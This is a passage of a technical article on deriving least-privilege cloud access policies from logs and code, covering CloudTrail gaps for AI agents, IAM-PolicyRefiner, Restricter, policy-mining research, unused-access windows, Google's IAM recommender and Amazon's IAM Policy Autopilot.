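AWS classifies requests that pass through its own MCP servers as data events. Its policy-drafting feature doesn't identify individual actions in data events, so it may miss much of what an agent did even when the log is complete. Shell commands, which coding assistants such as Claude Code can run, leave a larger gap. A company can remove the shell from agents that don't need it, but coding assistants usually need it.

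Matching the records is also tedious, because CloudTrail entries are in no particular order and a tool's name in the log may differ from its name in the agent's own records. For example, `aws___retrieve_skill` becomes `retrieve_skill`.

### Shared credentials

When several people use an agent with one credential, the cloud log may attribute all their requests to the agent. *New White Paper*, from Teleport, which sells access-control software, gives an example in which Alice should see only her own data, Bob needs access to his team's data, and Carol should have no access. By default, the audit trail shows that the agent acted but not which of them asked it to.

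In the notation used above, the log gives the tool only the combined set

*U*(agent) = *U*(Alice) ∪ *U*(Bob) ∪ *U*(Carol)

and there is no way to recover the three separate sets from it. A policy based on the combined set would keep Bob's broader access and make it available to Alice and Carol too. It would also keep any access that only Carol had used, although she should not have had any. A longer observation window would only add more requests to the mixture. The agent's software has to record the user at the time of each call.

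The same thing happens when a developer lends an agent their credentials. If the developer deletes test files and the agent only reads logs, CloudTrail shows one role that does both, so a tool could not tell that the agent doesn't need to delete anything. Giving the agent its own role would solve this and also let the company remove the agent's access without affecting the developer's.

### Cost and privacy

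Basic logging is fairly cheap. AWS delivers one copy of management events free and charges $0.10 per 100,000 data events. AWS (2025) says data events can run to thousands a minute. At 5,000 a minute, an account would produce 216 million in a 30-day month and pay $216 for them, before storage and analysis. Keeping logs in a searchable form costs more. In one AWS example, a company pays $768 to load a month's logs (1 TB) into AWS's search service and keep them for a year.

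AWS will produce five-minute summaries of data events for a further $0.03 per 100,000 events, showing details such as the most common actions and the error rate. These summaries are useful for spotting unusual activity but less suitable for writing a policy, because they may leave out a rare action that the job still needs.

Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than cost. AWS's sample log entry for an agent's tool call contains both the request and the response. If an agent looks up someone's salary, the figure could end up in the log, where people with no access to the payroll system might read it. The user's instruction may also contain personal details. A permission tool doesn't need the response to determine which permissions a call required, so a company could delete responses early, although it might later need them to investigate an incident. The call's arguments are harder to do without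 because they identify the resource.

The tool that reads the logs is also a non-human identity with its own permissions. In AWS's example policy, the role used by the policy-drafting feature can read every file in the bucket that holds the logs. If those logs contain agents' responses, the role can read those too, including any salaries they mention.

Google removes user IDs and drops rare patterns of use before training the model that predicts which permissions people will need. A company reviewing a service account can often remove names from its own logs, because the account's permissions don't depend on who asked for the work. But it can't safely drop rare patterns, because they include the reporting job's yearly read of the ledger.

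## How does a record of past use become a tighter policy?

Allowing only the requests in a log is the obvious way to turn it into a policy, but this can block requests that are needed later. Suppose the reporting job has fetched three files from the sales-records bucket this year: `2026-01.csv`, `2026-02.csv` and `2026-03.csv`. A policy that names only those three files removes all the access the job has not used, but the job breaks in April, when it requests `2026-04.csv` and AWS denies access.

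Such a policy overfits the log, matching the recorded requests so closely that it blocks new ones of the same kind. An engineer would guess that the job needs the monthly sales files, but a tool has only the three names and could generalise from them in many ways. Allowing `2026-*` would work until the end of the year, while `*` would let the job read anything anyone puts in the bucket.

*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes IAM-PolicyRefiner, an AWS tool that makes this choice by a fixed method. The tool refines an existing policy, rewriting it to allow less while still allowing the recorded use. Because the tool starts from a policy that somebody wrote, that person can compare the two versions and see what changed. A policy that copied the log exactly would run to thousands of lines and would have to test details,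 such as the time of each request, that the original policy did not include.

### The narrowest readable policy

Let *P* be the existing policy and let *R*, in this section, be the set of logged requests that *P* allowed. IAM-PolicyRefiner looks for a new policy *P*′ such that

*R* ⊆ allowed(*P*′) ⊆ allowed(*P*)

where ⊆ means "is contained in" and allowed(*P*) is the set of all requests that *P* allows. The new policy must therefore allow everything in the log and nothing that the old policy refused. D’Antoni and colleagues call this soundness. It is a guarantee about the log and not about the work, so if the log leaves out file reads, the new policy may refuse them.

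Many policies are sound, including *P* itself and the copy of the log. The tool considers only readable ones, which keep *P*'s statements and the fields they test, and change only the values. It never edits a denial. It then picks a readable, sound policy that is tight, meaning that no other such policy allows strictly less.

The tool generalises because of the readability rule. If the reporting job's policy has one pattern for file names, `sales-records/*`, the tool has to find one narrower pattern that covers all three logged files. By default it keeps the longest prefix the names share and adds a wildcard, which gives `sales-records/2026-0*`. The job would now work in April but fail in October, because `2026-10.csv` does not begin with `2026-0`.

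### Climbing the lattice

The candidate policies form a lattice, in which one policy ranks above another if it allows everything the other does and more. The original policy is at the top, and a policy that allows nothing is at the bottom. Any two policies have a join, which is the unique narrowest candidate that allows everything either of them allows. For example, two policies that each allow a different folder are not ranked against each other, but their join allows both folders.

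IAM-PolicyRefiner finds its answer by least general generalisation, an idea that goes back to work by Gordon Plotkin in 1970 on learning logical formulas from examples. The tool first takes each logged request *r* separately and computes β(*r*), the narrowest candidate that allows it. It then joins the results:

*P*′ = β(*r*₁) ⊔ β(*r*₂) ⊔ … ⊔ β(*r*ₙ)

where ⊔ means "the join of". Any sound policy has to rank at least as high as every β(*r*), and the join is the lowest candidate that does. The order of the requests makes no difference, so the tool can divide a long log among many processors and join their results at the end.

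It can also work on each field of the policy separately, because narrowing one field of a permission never makes the policy allow more. For a field with a numerical limit, the join is the largest value seen, so if a policy allows values up to 5 and the log contains 1, 2 and 4, the new limit is 4. For text, the join is the longest beginning that all the values share, and for internet addresses, it is the smallest standard block that contains them all.

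Sometimes there is no single narrowest policy. If the log contains `aa` and `aaa` and the policy may use one wildcard, `aa*` and `*aa` both cover the log, and neither is narrower. Always using the shared beginning settles this case by selecting `aa*`. A similar choice arises when policy statements overlap. If one statement allows names that start with "a" and another allows names that end in "b", both allow a logged request for `ab`. The tool credits the request to whichever statement comes first. The new policy is still sound, but crediting the other statement might have produced a tighter one.

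### The teaching assistants' policy

D'Antoni and colleagues explain the method using the example of an instructor called Emma, whose teaching assistants download student submissions from a bucket named plclass and upload graded copies. Before term starts, Emma does not know the final folder names, the encryption key or the assistants' network addresses. She writes a broad policy with four statements (for listing, reading, writing and encryption), runs a mock version of the class, and gives the tool the resulting log.

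| Field | Emma's value | Values in the log | Refined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folder to list | `*` | `fall/sub/h1`, `fall/grade/t2` | `fall/*` |
| Read action | `s3:Get*` | `s3:GetObject` | `s3:GetObject` |
| Files to read | `plclass/*` | One in `fall/sub/t2`, one in `fall/grade/h1`, one in `fall/grade/t1` | `plclass/fall/*` |
| Write action | `s3:Put*` | `s3:PutObject` | `s3:PutObject` |
| Files to write | `plclass/*` | One in `fall/grade/h1`, one in `fall/grade/t1` | `plclass/fall/grade/*` |
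| Encryption action | `kms:*` | `kms:Encrypt`, `kms:Decrypt` | Those two actions |
| Encryption key | `instance645:*` | `instance645:key/5df8` | `instance645:key/5df8` |
| Internet address | Any | 10.226.204.212, 10.226.211.100, 10.226.104.212 | 10.226.0.0/16 |

The two folders in the first row match through `fall/`, after which one continues with "sub" and the other with "grade". The tool keeps the shared part and adds a wildcard.

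An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and "/16" means that the first 16 must match. All three addresses start with 10.226, which makes up those 16 bits. The next numbers are 204, 211 and 104, or 11001100, 11010011 and 01101000 in binary. The first two share three more bits, so those two addresses alone would have produced a /19 block of 8,192 addresses. The third differs at the 17th bit, so the tool has to stop at 16 bits and allow 65,536 addresses.

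The encryption actions need a different rule. "Encrypt" and "Decrypt" start with different letters, so a pattern based on a shared prefix would still be `kms:*`, and the assistants could still schedule keys for deletion, for example. The refined policy lists the two actions instead. This requires a finer lattice, in which a field can hold a short list of exact values before the tool uses a pattern.

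The refined policy resolves one of Emma's two worries about the broad policy. Assistants can no longer overwrite students' submissions by accident, because they can upload only to the folder for graded work. But they can still open submissions from groups they do not teach. The refined policy lets them read everything under `fall/`, because the log includes several groups' folders and Emma's policy has no field that links an assistant to a group. If she runs the class again in spring under a folder called `spring/`, the assistants will have no access to it.

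### Starting from what the policy should refuse

Sometimes a company knows which requests it wants to stop. AWS, for example, reports permissions that a role has not used for some time. D’Antoni and colleagues built a second version of the tool, IAM-PolicyRefinerNeg, that works from a list *F* of requests to refuse. Looking for the tightest policy would be pointless here, since a policy that refuses everything also refuses *F*. The tool looks instead for the most permissive policy that satisfies

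allowed(*P*′) ⊆ allowed(*P*) − *F*

To exclude something a policy allows, the tool adds a denial, which overrides the existing permissions. Narrowing the permissions instead would have no unique answer. If a policy allows `*` and the tool has to exclude `aaa`, it could switch to `b*`, `c*` or many other patterns, none of which is more permissive than the rest. The tool computes the narrowest denial that covers everything in *F*, using the same joining method as before, so that the policy still allows as much as possible.

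The first attempt used AWS's reports of actions that had gone unused over 180 days, for six roles from two accounts. For every role, the tool proposed denying all actions on all resources, because the unused actions came from different AWS services. For example, `s3:DeleteObject` and `lambda:DeleteFunction` start with different letters, so the narrowest pattern that covers both is `*`.

The researchers then let the tool list exact action names and shorten the list with a wildcard only where that would not block an action that should stay. With this change, it removed an average of 56.58% of each role's actions, ranging from 18.18% to 97.7%. It could not narrow the resources because AWS's reports listed unused actions but not the resources they applied to.

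The reverse version leaves wildcards such as `ec2:Describe*` in place, so a role will usually still get permission for new actions that AWS adds. The first version usually replaces them, so the role probably won't.

### Tests on eleven roles

D’Antoni and colleagues tested the main version on 11 real roles from four AWS accounts that coworkers had volunteered, though the paper describes these as development accounts. Each role's log covered three consecutive months in 2023 and contained between about 65,000 and 322,000 requests.

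| Role | Requests | Seconds on 1 processor | Seconds on 96 | Actions before | Actions after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,568 | 5.36 | 1.00 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 197,100 | 75.33 | 5.46 | 726 | 20 | 97% |
| 7 | 76,748 | 10.35 | 1.14 | 7 | 4 | 43% |
| 10 | 92,521 | 13.37 | 1.31 | 83 | 13 | 84% |
| 11 | 322,100 | 53.92 | 5.45 | 235 | 2 | 99% |

Tightening a policy is fast enough to be practical. The slowest case, role 3, took about 75 seconds on a single processor. Its new policy kept 12 of the original 76 statements, because no request in the log had used the other 64.

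The tool removed 76.46% of a role's actions on average. The paper gives 50% as the smallest reduction, but role 7 lost only three of its seven actions. Across all 11 roles, the number of allowed actions fell from 1,278 to 67, about 95%. Roles 3 and 11 accounted for most of that drop, much as wildcards accounted for most of the excess that PrivLess found in public code. Several of the policies were managed policies written for common uses, including one that allowed 80 actions.

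The tool also narrowed or removed 87.79% of the resource values on average. This figure is harder to interpret because a change from `*` to `a*` counts the same as a change from `*` to a single file.

To check for overfitting, the researchers refined each policy using only the first part of its log and then counted how many requests in the whole log the new policy allowed. With the first 5% of requests, the policies for six of the 11 roles allowed everything. With the first 10%, the policy for role 10 allowed only 62% of the log. That figure includes the 10% used to refine the policy, so it must have allowed only about 58% of the remaining requests. Some roles created resources and wrote data early in the log, then deleted the resources or moved the data elsewhere later. With the first half of the log, the policies for all 11 roles allowed every request.

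This result is good evidence that the method handles new file names and similar small changes. It provides little evidence about work that happens once a year, since all the requests came from the same three months, or about identities such as AI agents whose work may not repeat. The test also measures only under-grants, so the original policies, which allowed every request in the log, would have scored 100% too. A separate AWS checker confirmed that each new policy allowed less than the original, and the counts of actions are further evidence of this. Nobody established which of the remaining 67 actions the roles needed.

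### One bad request

The method relies on the log containing only legitimate requests. D'Antoni and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote and defend it because companies often run an application in a trial mode before opening it to users, as Emma did. A company that wants to clean up a ten-year-old service account has only the log of ordinary operation, which may include mistakes and intrusions.

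A single request can undo the tightening of a field, because the refined policy has to allow everything in the log. Suppose a thief uses an assistant's credentials to decrypt one file from an address that begins with 203. The assistants' addresses begin with 10. In binary, 203 starts with a 1 and 10 starts with a 0, so the addresses share no leading bits, and the refined policy would accept requests from any address, as Emma's original did. Similarly, if an assistant opens a file in `plclass/exams/` by mistake, the refined policy goes back to allowing reads of `plclass/*`.

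The harm is limited because the refined policy never allows more than the original. Requests that AWS denied don't affect the refined policy either, because *R* includes only requests that the original policy allowed. AWS's own policy-drafting feature lacks this protection because it includes denied requests. But an intruder can keep a permission by using it once in every observation window. The log contains no sign that anything is wrong, and the tool reports only that it could not narrow the field.

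Discarding rare requests before refining would remove some of these outliers, but someone would have to check each request first, because some rare ones are legitimate, such as the reporting job's yearly read of the ledger.

### Adding conditions with Restricter

IAM-PolicyRefiner could not restrict Emma's assistants to their own groups because it only changes values already in the policy. Restricter, a tool from *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter* (Wu, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026), can add new conditions. It works on policies in Cedar, an open-source language from AWS that developers use to control access inside their own applications. Cedar supports attribute-based access control, in which rules refer to properties of the user and the resource, such as a user's department or a document's owner, instead of listing names.

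In the researchers' example, a conference receives more papers than usual, so it divides them into subject areas and assigns each reviewer to one area. The organisers keep last year's policy, which lets any reviewer read any paper. In the log, reviewers open only papers in their own area. Restricter therefore adds the condition `principal.pcMember == resource.area`, which requires the reviewer's area to match the paper's. Unlike a list of names, this condition also works for reviewers and papers that are not in the log.

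Restricter takes each rule that permits something and repeats the following steps:

1. It collects the logged requests that the rule allows.
2. It picks a few requests that the rule would allow but that do not appear in the log. In the experiments it picked three at a time.
3. It draws up a list of possible conditions from the application's data model, for example that two attributes are equal or that a user belongs to a certain set.
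4. It searches for a condition that keeps every logged request and blocks at least one of the requests from step 2.
5. If it finds one, it adds the condition to the rule and starts again. If not, it tries other requests, and in the experiments it gave up on a rule after two failures.

Restricter performs the search in step 4 with a solver for syntax-guided synthesis, a technique for finding an expression of a given form that meets a set of logical requirements. It joins every new condition to the rule with "and", so the rule can only become narrower. Restricter tightens one rule at a time because tightening a whole policy at once was too slow even for moderately sized policies.

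Restricter is most likely to go wrong in step 2. If it picks legitimate access that nobody has used yet, it may find a condition that blocks that access, creating an under-grant.

Wu and colleagues could not obtain real policies and logs, so they built two test systems, one modelled on Google Classroom and one on the conference software HotCRP. For each they wrote a tight policy, then loosened some of its rules by deleting a condition. They generated random users, resources and logs, and checked whether Restricter would restore the missing condition. They also varied log density from 30% to 100%. Density apparently means the share of legitimate requests that a log contains.

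Restricter restored the intended condition in all the loosened classroom rules and in two of the five loosened conference rules. The paper gives the total as six out of eight, but if there were eight rules in all, this breakdown adds up to five. In the other three conference rules, Restricter removed some of the excess access and kept most of the legitimate access. In the one conference rule the paper plots in detail, Restricter left less excess access and removed less legitimate access as the log became denser, probably because it then had fewer legitimate requests to pick by mistake.

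These tests can measure over-grants as well as under-grants because the researchers wrote the correct policy themselves. The tests are less realistic, though, because the logs came from a program that followed the tight policy, so they contained no accidental or malicious requests. Each policy tested was also missing only one condition, which it had previously contained. Restricter can add several simple conditions joined by "and", but it cannot yet construct a condition that uses "or". If two rules allow the same request, Restricter has to tighten both before the request is denied.

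Wu and colleagues could not compare Restricter directly with IAM-PolicyRefiner because earlier researchers had released neither their tools nor their test cases. Wu and colleagues have since released their own code, case studies and test generator. The two tools also suit different policies. Tightening an AWS policy often means narrowing names and paths, which works well when the ones in use begin the same way. Cedar policies depend more on relationships between users and resources. For example, a tool could not learn from shared beginnings that reviewers keep to their own area.

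### Mining policies from sparse logs

Both tools build on older research into policy mining, in which an algorithm writes a complete policy from scratch, usually to help an organisation move from lists or roles to attribute-based rules. In *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies*, Xu and Stoller (2013) introduced what they believed was the first algorithm for producing such rules. It took a full list of who may do what, picked one entry, wrote a rule for it, and loosened the rule to cover more entries. It then merged and simplified the rules and kept the best. Stoller later worked on Restricter.

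With a full list of permissions, an algorithm can reject any rule that allows something not on the list. A log omits permitted requests that nobody made, so the same test would reject every rule that generalises beyond the log. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (Xu and Stoller, 2014) therefore adapts the method to let rules allow some requests that are not in the log, though it is difficult to decide how many.

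Policies mined from a log get worse as the log gets sparser. Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, calls a log sparse if it contains less than 10% of all possible requests, and found that three real logs, one from ETH Zurich and two from Amazon, were all sparse. Given sparse logs, Xu and Stoller's algorithm produced policies that allowed almost none of the requests they should have, while other algorithms produced rules that were too broad.

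Suppose a log shows that a company's French engineers, secretaries and managers all received access to a system, and that no French technician ever asked for it. The rule "allow everyone in France" matches every request in the log, so it gets a perfect score on many standard measures, but there is no evidence that technicians should have access. Cotrini Jimenez's algorithm, Rhapsody, uses a measure called reliability that gives such rules a low score. In most of the tests, its policies allowed more than 80% of the requests they should have allowed and almost none of those they should have denied. The competing algorithms that produced broad rules either allowed over 10% of the requests they should have denied or, with stricter settings, allowed less than 40% of those they should have allowed.

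Testing a policy on a held-back part of the log does not reveal that the rule is too broad, because the technicians are missing from that part too. More than 95% of the requests in the three logs had been authorised, and Cotrini Jimenez attributes the few denials mostly to human error, so the logs contain hardly any examples of what an attacker would try. Cotrini Jimenez therefore also tests policies on requests that are not in the log. In 80% of cases, this led to a policy at least as good as the one chosen by the usual test. IAM-PolicyRefiner's held-out test has the same weakness, although the tool can never allow more than the policy it started from.

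Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, make the balance between the two errors an explicit setting. Their algorithm, which they tested on 4.7 million events from AWS logs, generates many candidate rules and gives each a score:

score = coverage + ω × (1 − excess)

Coverage is the share of the remaining log entries that the rule allows. Excess is the share of all possible requests that the rule allows but that don't appear in those entries. A company that worries more about granting too much access than about interrupting work can choose a larger ω. The algorithm keeps the rule with the best score, sets aside the log entries it covers, and repeats until it has covered the whole log.

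Sanders and Yue then tested each policy on the period right after the one it came from, which is closer to how a company would use it than a random split. They found fewer errors of both kinds than with a method that produces roles. Even a low rate of over-grants can mean a large number of them, however, because some experiments had billions of possible requests. A policy that wrongly allows 0.1% of a billion requests makes a million over-grants. They also count a permission as an over-grant whenever nobody used it in the test period, which again treats unused access as unneeded.

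Later researchers have tried other ways to find the patterns. *An Automatic Attribute Based Access Control Policy Extraction from Access Logs* (Karimi, Aldairi and colleagues, 2020) uses machine learning to group similar log entries, then derives rules from the groups. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) uses language models instead. It instructs them to write as few rules as possible, to write no rule that would allow a request the log shows as denied, and to accept that some allowed requests may stop working if this makes the rules simpler. IAM-PolicyRefiner never blocks allowed requests to simplify the rules. The ban on allowing denied requests is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the logs Cotrini Jimenez studied contained so few denied requests.

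None of these methods can determine how a policy should treat requests unlike any in the log. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019), which presents a general method for building mining algorithms, reports that its attribute-based policies correctly authorised at least 40% of future requests in every case and 80% in some. The logs contained barely 7% of all possible requests. The paper concludes that an administrator must review every mined policy and decide how to treat groups of requests that the log hardly covers, so mined policies must be simple enough to review. Wu and colleagues likewise intend Restricter's changes as proposals for an administrator to check. In the conference example, the administrator would ask the organisers whether reviewers will ever need to read a paper from another area.

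## How can a tool tell an unneeded permission from one not yet used?

A permission that nobody will ever need looks the same in a log as one that a job will need next month, because neither has any entries. An administrator can ask the job's owner, but few owners will answer questions about thousands of permissions. It helps to know how often a log will miss a real need. For other evidence, Google's tool uses the activity of other identities, and a newer one from Amazon analyzes the program's code.

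### How often a window misses a rare need

Suppose the reporting job reads last year's ledger every January 2, and an engineer reviews its permissions on a random day of the year. A 90-day window has a 90/365 chance of including January 2, so the review will miss the job's need for ledger access about 75% of the time.

Other needs have no fixed date. If a need arises at random, on average λ times a year, the chance that it doesn't arise at all during a window of *w* days is

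e^(−λ*w*/365)

If a need arises four times a year, the chance that a 90-day window misses it is e^(−4 × 90/365), or about 37%. A job that runs on the first day of each quarter is just as frequent, but its runs are never more than 92 days apart, so a 90-day window would miss it on only about five days of the year. The formula assumes that each need arises independently. If needs come in bursts, such as several in one week, a window will miss them more often.

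| Need | 30-day window | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year, on a fixed date | 92% missed | 75% | 51% | 0% |
| Four times a year, at random | 72% | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| Once a year on average, at random | 92% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| Once in five years on average, at random | 98% | 95% | 91% | 82% |

These are the odds for a single review, and repeated reviews make them worse. If the engineer reviews the reporting job every quarter with a 90-day window, at most one of the year's four windows can include January 2, so the tool will certainly flag the ledger permission within the year. A need that arises four times a year at random has about a 15% chance of appearing in all four windows.

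A tool can be right about nearly every permission and still break something. Suppose a service account has 1,000 permissions that it doesn't use regularly. It will never need 995 of them, and it needs each of the other five about four times a year, at random and independently. A tool that flags every permission not used in a 90-day log will flag the 995 and, on average, about two of the five. More than 99% of its recommendations are then correct, but there is a 90% chance that at least one will cause an under-grant.

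### What a longer window gains and costs

A one-year window would catch the ledger job. Customers can set the window for AWS's unused-access reports to anything from 1 to 365 days, according to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*. AWS's announcement of the feature gives the default as 90 days. The version in Security Hub, AWS's security dashboard, has a fixed window of 90 days, according to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*.

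A longer window delays the examination of new grants. AWS's analyser evaluates only permissions that have existed for the whole window. If a role received full administrator rights last month, an analyser with a 365-day window would produce no finding about them until next year.

A long window also preserves access for work that has ended. If a team used a role to move a database last February, the role would keep its access until this February under a one-year window. An intruder could keep a permission by using it once a year instead of once a quarter.

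Sanders and Yue studied AWS logs from a software company. The average user active in the first month performed 66 different actions that month, while the average over all 16 months was 168. Those groups differ because more people had joined by the end, but a one-month log still leaves out much of what people eventually do. When the researchers built policies from 7 to 60 days of logs, longer windows generally allowed more of the work that followed, but also more access that nobody then used. On a measure that combines blocked work and unused access, 30 days scored slightly better than 60.

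Changing the method also improved the policy, even with less data. With 30 days of logs, their attribute-based rules correctly allowed more requests than a simple role-based method did with 120 days. The role-based method, from their earlier paper *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (2018), grants only what appears in the logs, while the rules also cover similar requests.

These results are for human users. Sanders and Yue excluded requests made by software because those requests were so consistent that policies for them were easy to write. Microsoft's *Phase 2*, a guide to its discontinued permissions product, recommends starting with non-human identities because their activity varies less from day to day. This consistency is a reason to expect fewer mistakes with service accounts, but it is little evidence about tasks that run once a year.

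Records that go back further may lack the necessary detail. AWS keeps the date an identity last used each service for at least 400 days, which would cover a yearly job that runs a month late. But the reporting job uses S3 for every report, so if the ledger is also in S3, the date for S3 will be recent whether or not the job has read the ledger.

Disaster recovery is the hardest case because its permissions may go unused for years and then be essential. Sonrai Security's *Why IAM Access Analyzer Tells You About Unused Permissions* gives a recovery role as an example of legitimate access that looks unused over 90 days. If a company needs its recovery role once every five years on average, there is an 82% chance that the role won't be used during a one-year window. Reducing that chance to 5% would take a window of about 15 years.

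AWS lets customers exempt such roles. In an example from AWS's *Customize the scope of IAM Access Analyzer unused access analysis*, a company excludes the roles its security team uses for audits and incident response, all tagged "team: security". This stops the false alarms, but it also hides real over-grants on those roles. A recovery role often has access to every backup, so it needs another kind of review. A company could run a recovery drill and give the log to a tool, much as Emma did with her mock class.

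For scheduled jobs, the schedule is better evidence than a log. Token Security (2026) recommends checking activity logs against job schedules, owners' notes and disaster-recovery needs before removing anything. A schedule that shows a job due on January 2 would be enough reason to keep the ledger permission, provided someone knows which permissions the job needs.

### Google's predictions from other users

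Google's IAM recommender, which suggests smaller roles, predicts some of the needed permissions that are missing from the usage log. *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender* (Wang and Yadav, 2019) explains that 90 days of history can leave out permissions an identity still needs, because people go on holiday and some scheduled jobs run very rarely.

The recommender uses at most the last 90 days of activity and, by default, makes no recommendations until it has 90 days of data. For roles granted on a project, an administrator can shorten the wait to 30 or 60 days, although Google Cloud warns that this might make the recommendations less accurate. An administrator can't extend the window beyond 90 days, so the recommender relies on its model to identify needed permissions that are used less often than that.

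In the notation used earlier, *G* is what an identity has been granted and *U* is what it has used. The recommender estimates what the identity needs as

*U* ∪ *I*, where *I* ⊆ *G* − *U*

*I* is the set of unused permissions that a machine-learning model predicts the identity will need. The model chooses them using three kinds of evidence:

- **Use by others.** If many users who need permissions A and B also need C, the model may keep C for an identity that has used only A and B.
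- **Google's ready-made roles.** If Google's engineers put two permissions in the same role, they probably expected customers to need them together.
- **Similar names.** The model represents each permission's name as a point in space, with related names close together. For example, `bigquery.datasets.get` and `bigquery.tables.list` are close, so an identity that has used one is more likely to keep the other.

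The recommender then looks for a role, or a combination of roles, that covers both the used and predicted permissions. According to *Under the hood* (Yadav and Zhang, 2020), the recommender ranks the choices by security risk and picks the least risky.

In one of Google's examples, a service account has the Editor role, with 5,069 permissions. Over 90 days, the account used four of them, to create, delete, fetch and list stored files. The model predicts that the account will also need `resourcemanager.projects.get`, which lets it read a project's details. The recommender suggests replacing Editor with Storage Object Admin, a role that covers all five permissions and gives full control of stored files.

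Ready-made roles usually include some permissions that the identity has neither used nor been predicted to need. The recommender can instead propose a new custom role with only the recommended permissions. But the company has to maintain custom roles itself, and the recommender stops proposing new ones once a project has 25 or an organisation has 100.

The model is most likely to help with needs that are rare for one identity but common among Google's customers. For example, thousands of programs that store files may also look up project details, so the model can learn that pattern. It can't learn much about one company's yearly ledger job, because the training data leaves out uncommon patterns. Google can adapt the model to an organisation, but a job that runs once a year provides little to learn from.

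The model also needs some activity to predict from. In another of Google's examples, a user has used none of a role's six permissions for 90 days, so the recommender suggests removing the whole role. If the ledger were in a separate project, where the reporting job did nothing for the rest of the year, the recommender would probably suggest removing the job's role there too.

The same evidence can lead the model to keep unneeded permissions. A ready-made role suits a typical customer, so a particular job may not need all the permissions in it. The model presumably treats `storage.objects.get` and `storage.objects.delete` as similar because of their names, but a program that reads files may have no reason to delete them.

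### What Google has published about accuracy

Google's 2019 and 2020 articles and its current documentation give no error rate for these predictions. In its best-practice guide, Google says the recommender never suggests a role that omits a permission used in the last 90 days, but it also says it cannot guarantee that a recommendation won't break access.

Yadav and Zhang describe checks on the recommender. It replays access logs every day against customers' latest policies, compares the new recommendations with a baseline, and stops issuing them if they differ too much. This would catch recommendations that suddenly went wrong because of faulty data, but not a model that had been missing one need in ten all along, since the baseline would contain the same mistakes.

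The customer results are counts of permissions removed. Yadav and Zhang report in *Achieve least privilege with less effort using IAM Recommender* (2020) that Veolia, a French resource-management company, removed 1.2 million permissions from more than 1,000 user and service accounts. They don't say how many of those permissions Veolia later had to restore. As in the example of the account with 1,000 permissions, most accounts could have broken jobs even if a large number of the removals were correct.

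Google could test the model by giving it an old 90-day log and checking its predictions against the following year. It would be useful to measure the share of permissions first used in that year that the model had kept, and the share of kept permissions that still went unused. AWS would be a natural comparison because it makes no such predictions. *Generating policy recommendations for unused access findings* says that AWS's replacement policies keep only the permissions an identity has used.

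### Reading the code instead

The code that reads the ledger exists in October, even though it won't run until January. Yeboah-Duako and Datta used this kind of evidence in PrivLess to measure excess access. Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) use it in *IAM Policy Autopilot* to write a policy before an application has run. Their tool, from Amazon, analyses source code in Python, Java, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. It works in three stages, called extract, enrich and generate.

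**Extract.** The tool searches the code for calls to AWS's programming libraries and works out which service each call uses. The call's name is not always enough, because 1,257 of AWS's 14,283 distinct operation names belong to more than one service, and `TagResource` belongs to 256. In Python, for example, `put_object` could store a file in S3 or in MediaStore, a service for video. If the call includes a parameter named `Bucket`, the tool selects S3, because the MediaStore version has no such parameter.

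Some calls also make other calls internally. For example, an upload function may send a small file in one request but split a large file into parts, which takes three further operations. The tool has a list of these functions and the operations each one uses.

In the enrichment step, the tool uses AWS's current reference data to look up the permissions for each operation. It then adds permissions for requests that one AWS service makes to another on the program's behalf.

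The researchers' main example is a function that uploads a file to S3. Its code calls only `PutObject`. In the script that sets up the bucket, a developer has switched on encryption with a key held in KMS, AWS's key-management service. When the function uploads a file, S3 requests a data key from KMS, and AWS checks that the function's role has `kms:GenerateDataKey`. Without that permission, the upload fails, even though the function's code doesn't refer to KMS or encryption.

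The tool finds this permission in a map of the calls that AWS services make to one another. One such call may lead to another, so the tool has to follow the whole chain. Let *O* be the operations found in the code and *F*(*o*) the operations that *o* may cause in other services. The tool computes the smallest set *D* such that

*O* ⊆ *D*, and *F*(*o*) ⊆ *D* for every *o* in *D*

It starts with *O*, adds everything the map lists for those operations, and does the same for each new operation until there is nothing left to add. For the upload, the first step adds the KMS request and the next adds nothing.

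The tool generates a policy from the permissions. It combines statements only if they have the same resources and conditions, because combining a narrow statement with a broad one would extend the narrow one's permissions to more resources. For each permission, it lists the file and line of the call that requires it, or the chain of calls between services, so that a reviewer who doesn't recognise the permission can see why it's needed.

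For the upload function, the policy allows six actions for storing objects and one for KMS. A condition limits the KMS permission to requests that come through S3, so the function can't use it to call KMS directly. But the six storage actions include changing an object's access list and placing it under a legal hold, neither of which this function does. The tool includes them because a `PutObject` call with certain parameters can require them. Because the bucket's name is set outside the code, the policy allows uploads to any bucket.

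### How well the policies worked

Filieri and colleagues first tested the tool on ten small AI-generated applications, each translated into four languages. They ran each application on AWS with the policy under test. They found the minimum by removing actions from a working policy until removing any more would cause a failure.

The tool's policies were sufficient for nine of the ten applications in all four languages. The tenth queried Redshift, AWS's data warehouse, and the map was missing one of the calls between services that such a query triggers. The researchers have since added it, but they compile the map by hand, so other entries may be missing.

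On average, the policies allowed 2.2 to 4.4 times as many actions as the minimum, depending on the language. AWS's managed policies allowed 51 times the minimum, even when the researchers used the minimal policy to compute the best possible selection. A developer choosing by hand would probably do worse. An earlier code-analysis tool, iamfast, allowed fewer actions than the minimum on average, and its policies worked for only one of the ten applications.

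The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, to write policies that worked, without asking for least privilege. They repeated each request five times. The table gives the share of policies that worked under different instructions about how to name resources.

| Instruction | Given the application's code | Also given unrelated project files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 19% |
| Use a wildcard if unsure | 90% | 83% |
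| Always use a wildcard | 90% | 88% |

With good instructions, the model's policies worked as often as the tool's. They were also narrower, averaging about 1.45 times the minimum number of actions across all the experiments. Newer models may do better. The drop in the last column matters because coding assistants often read files unrelated to the policy.

Filieri and colleagues describe three ways in which language models produce policies that block legitimate requests:

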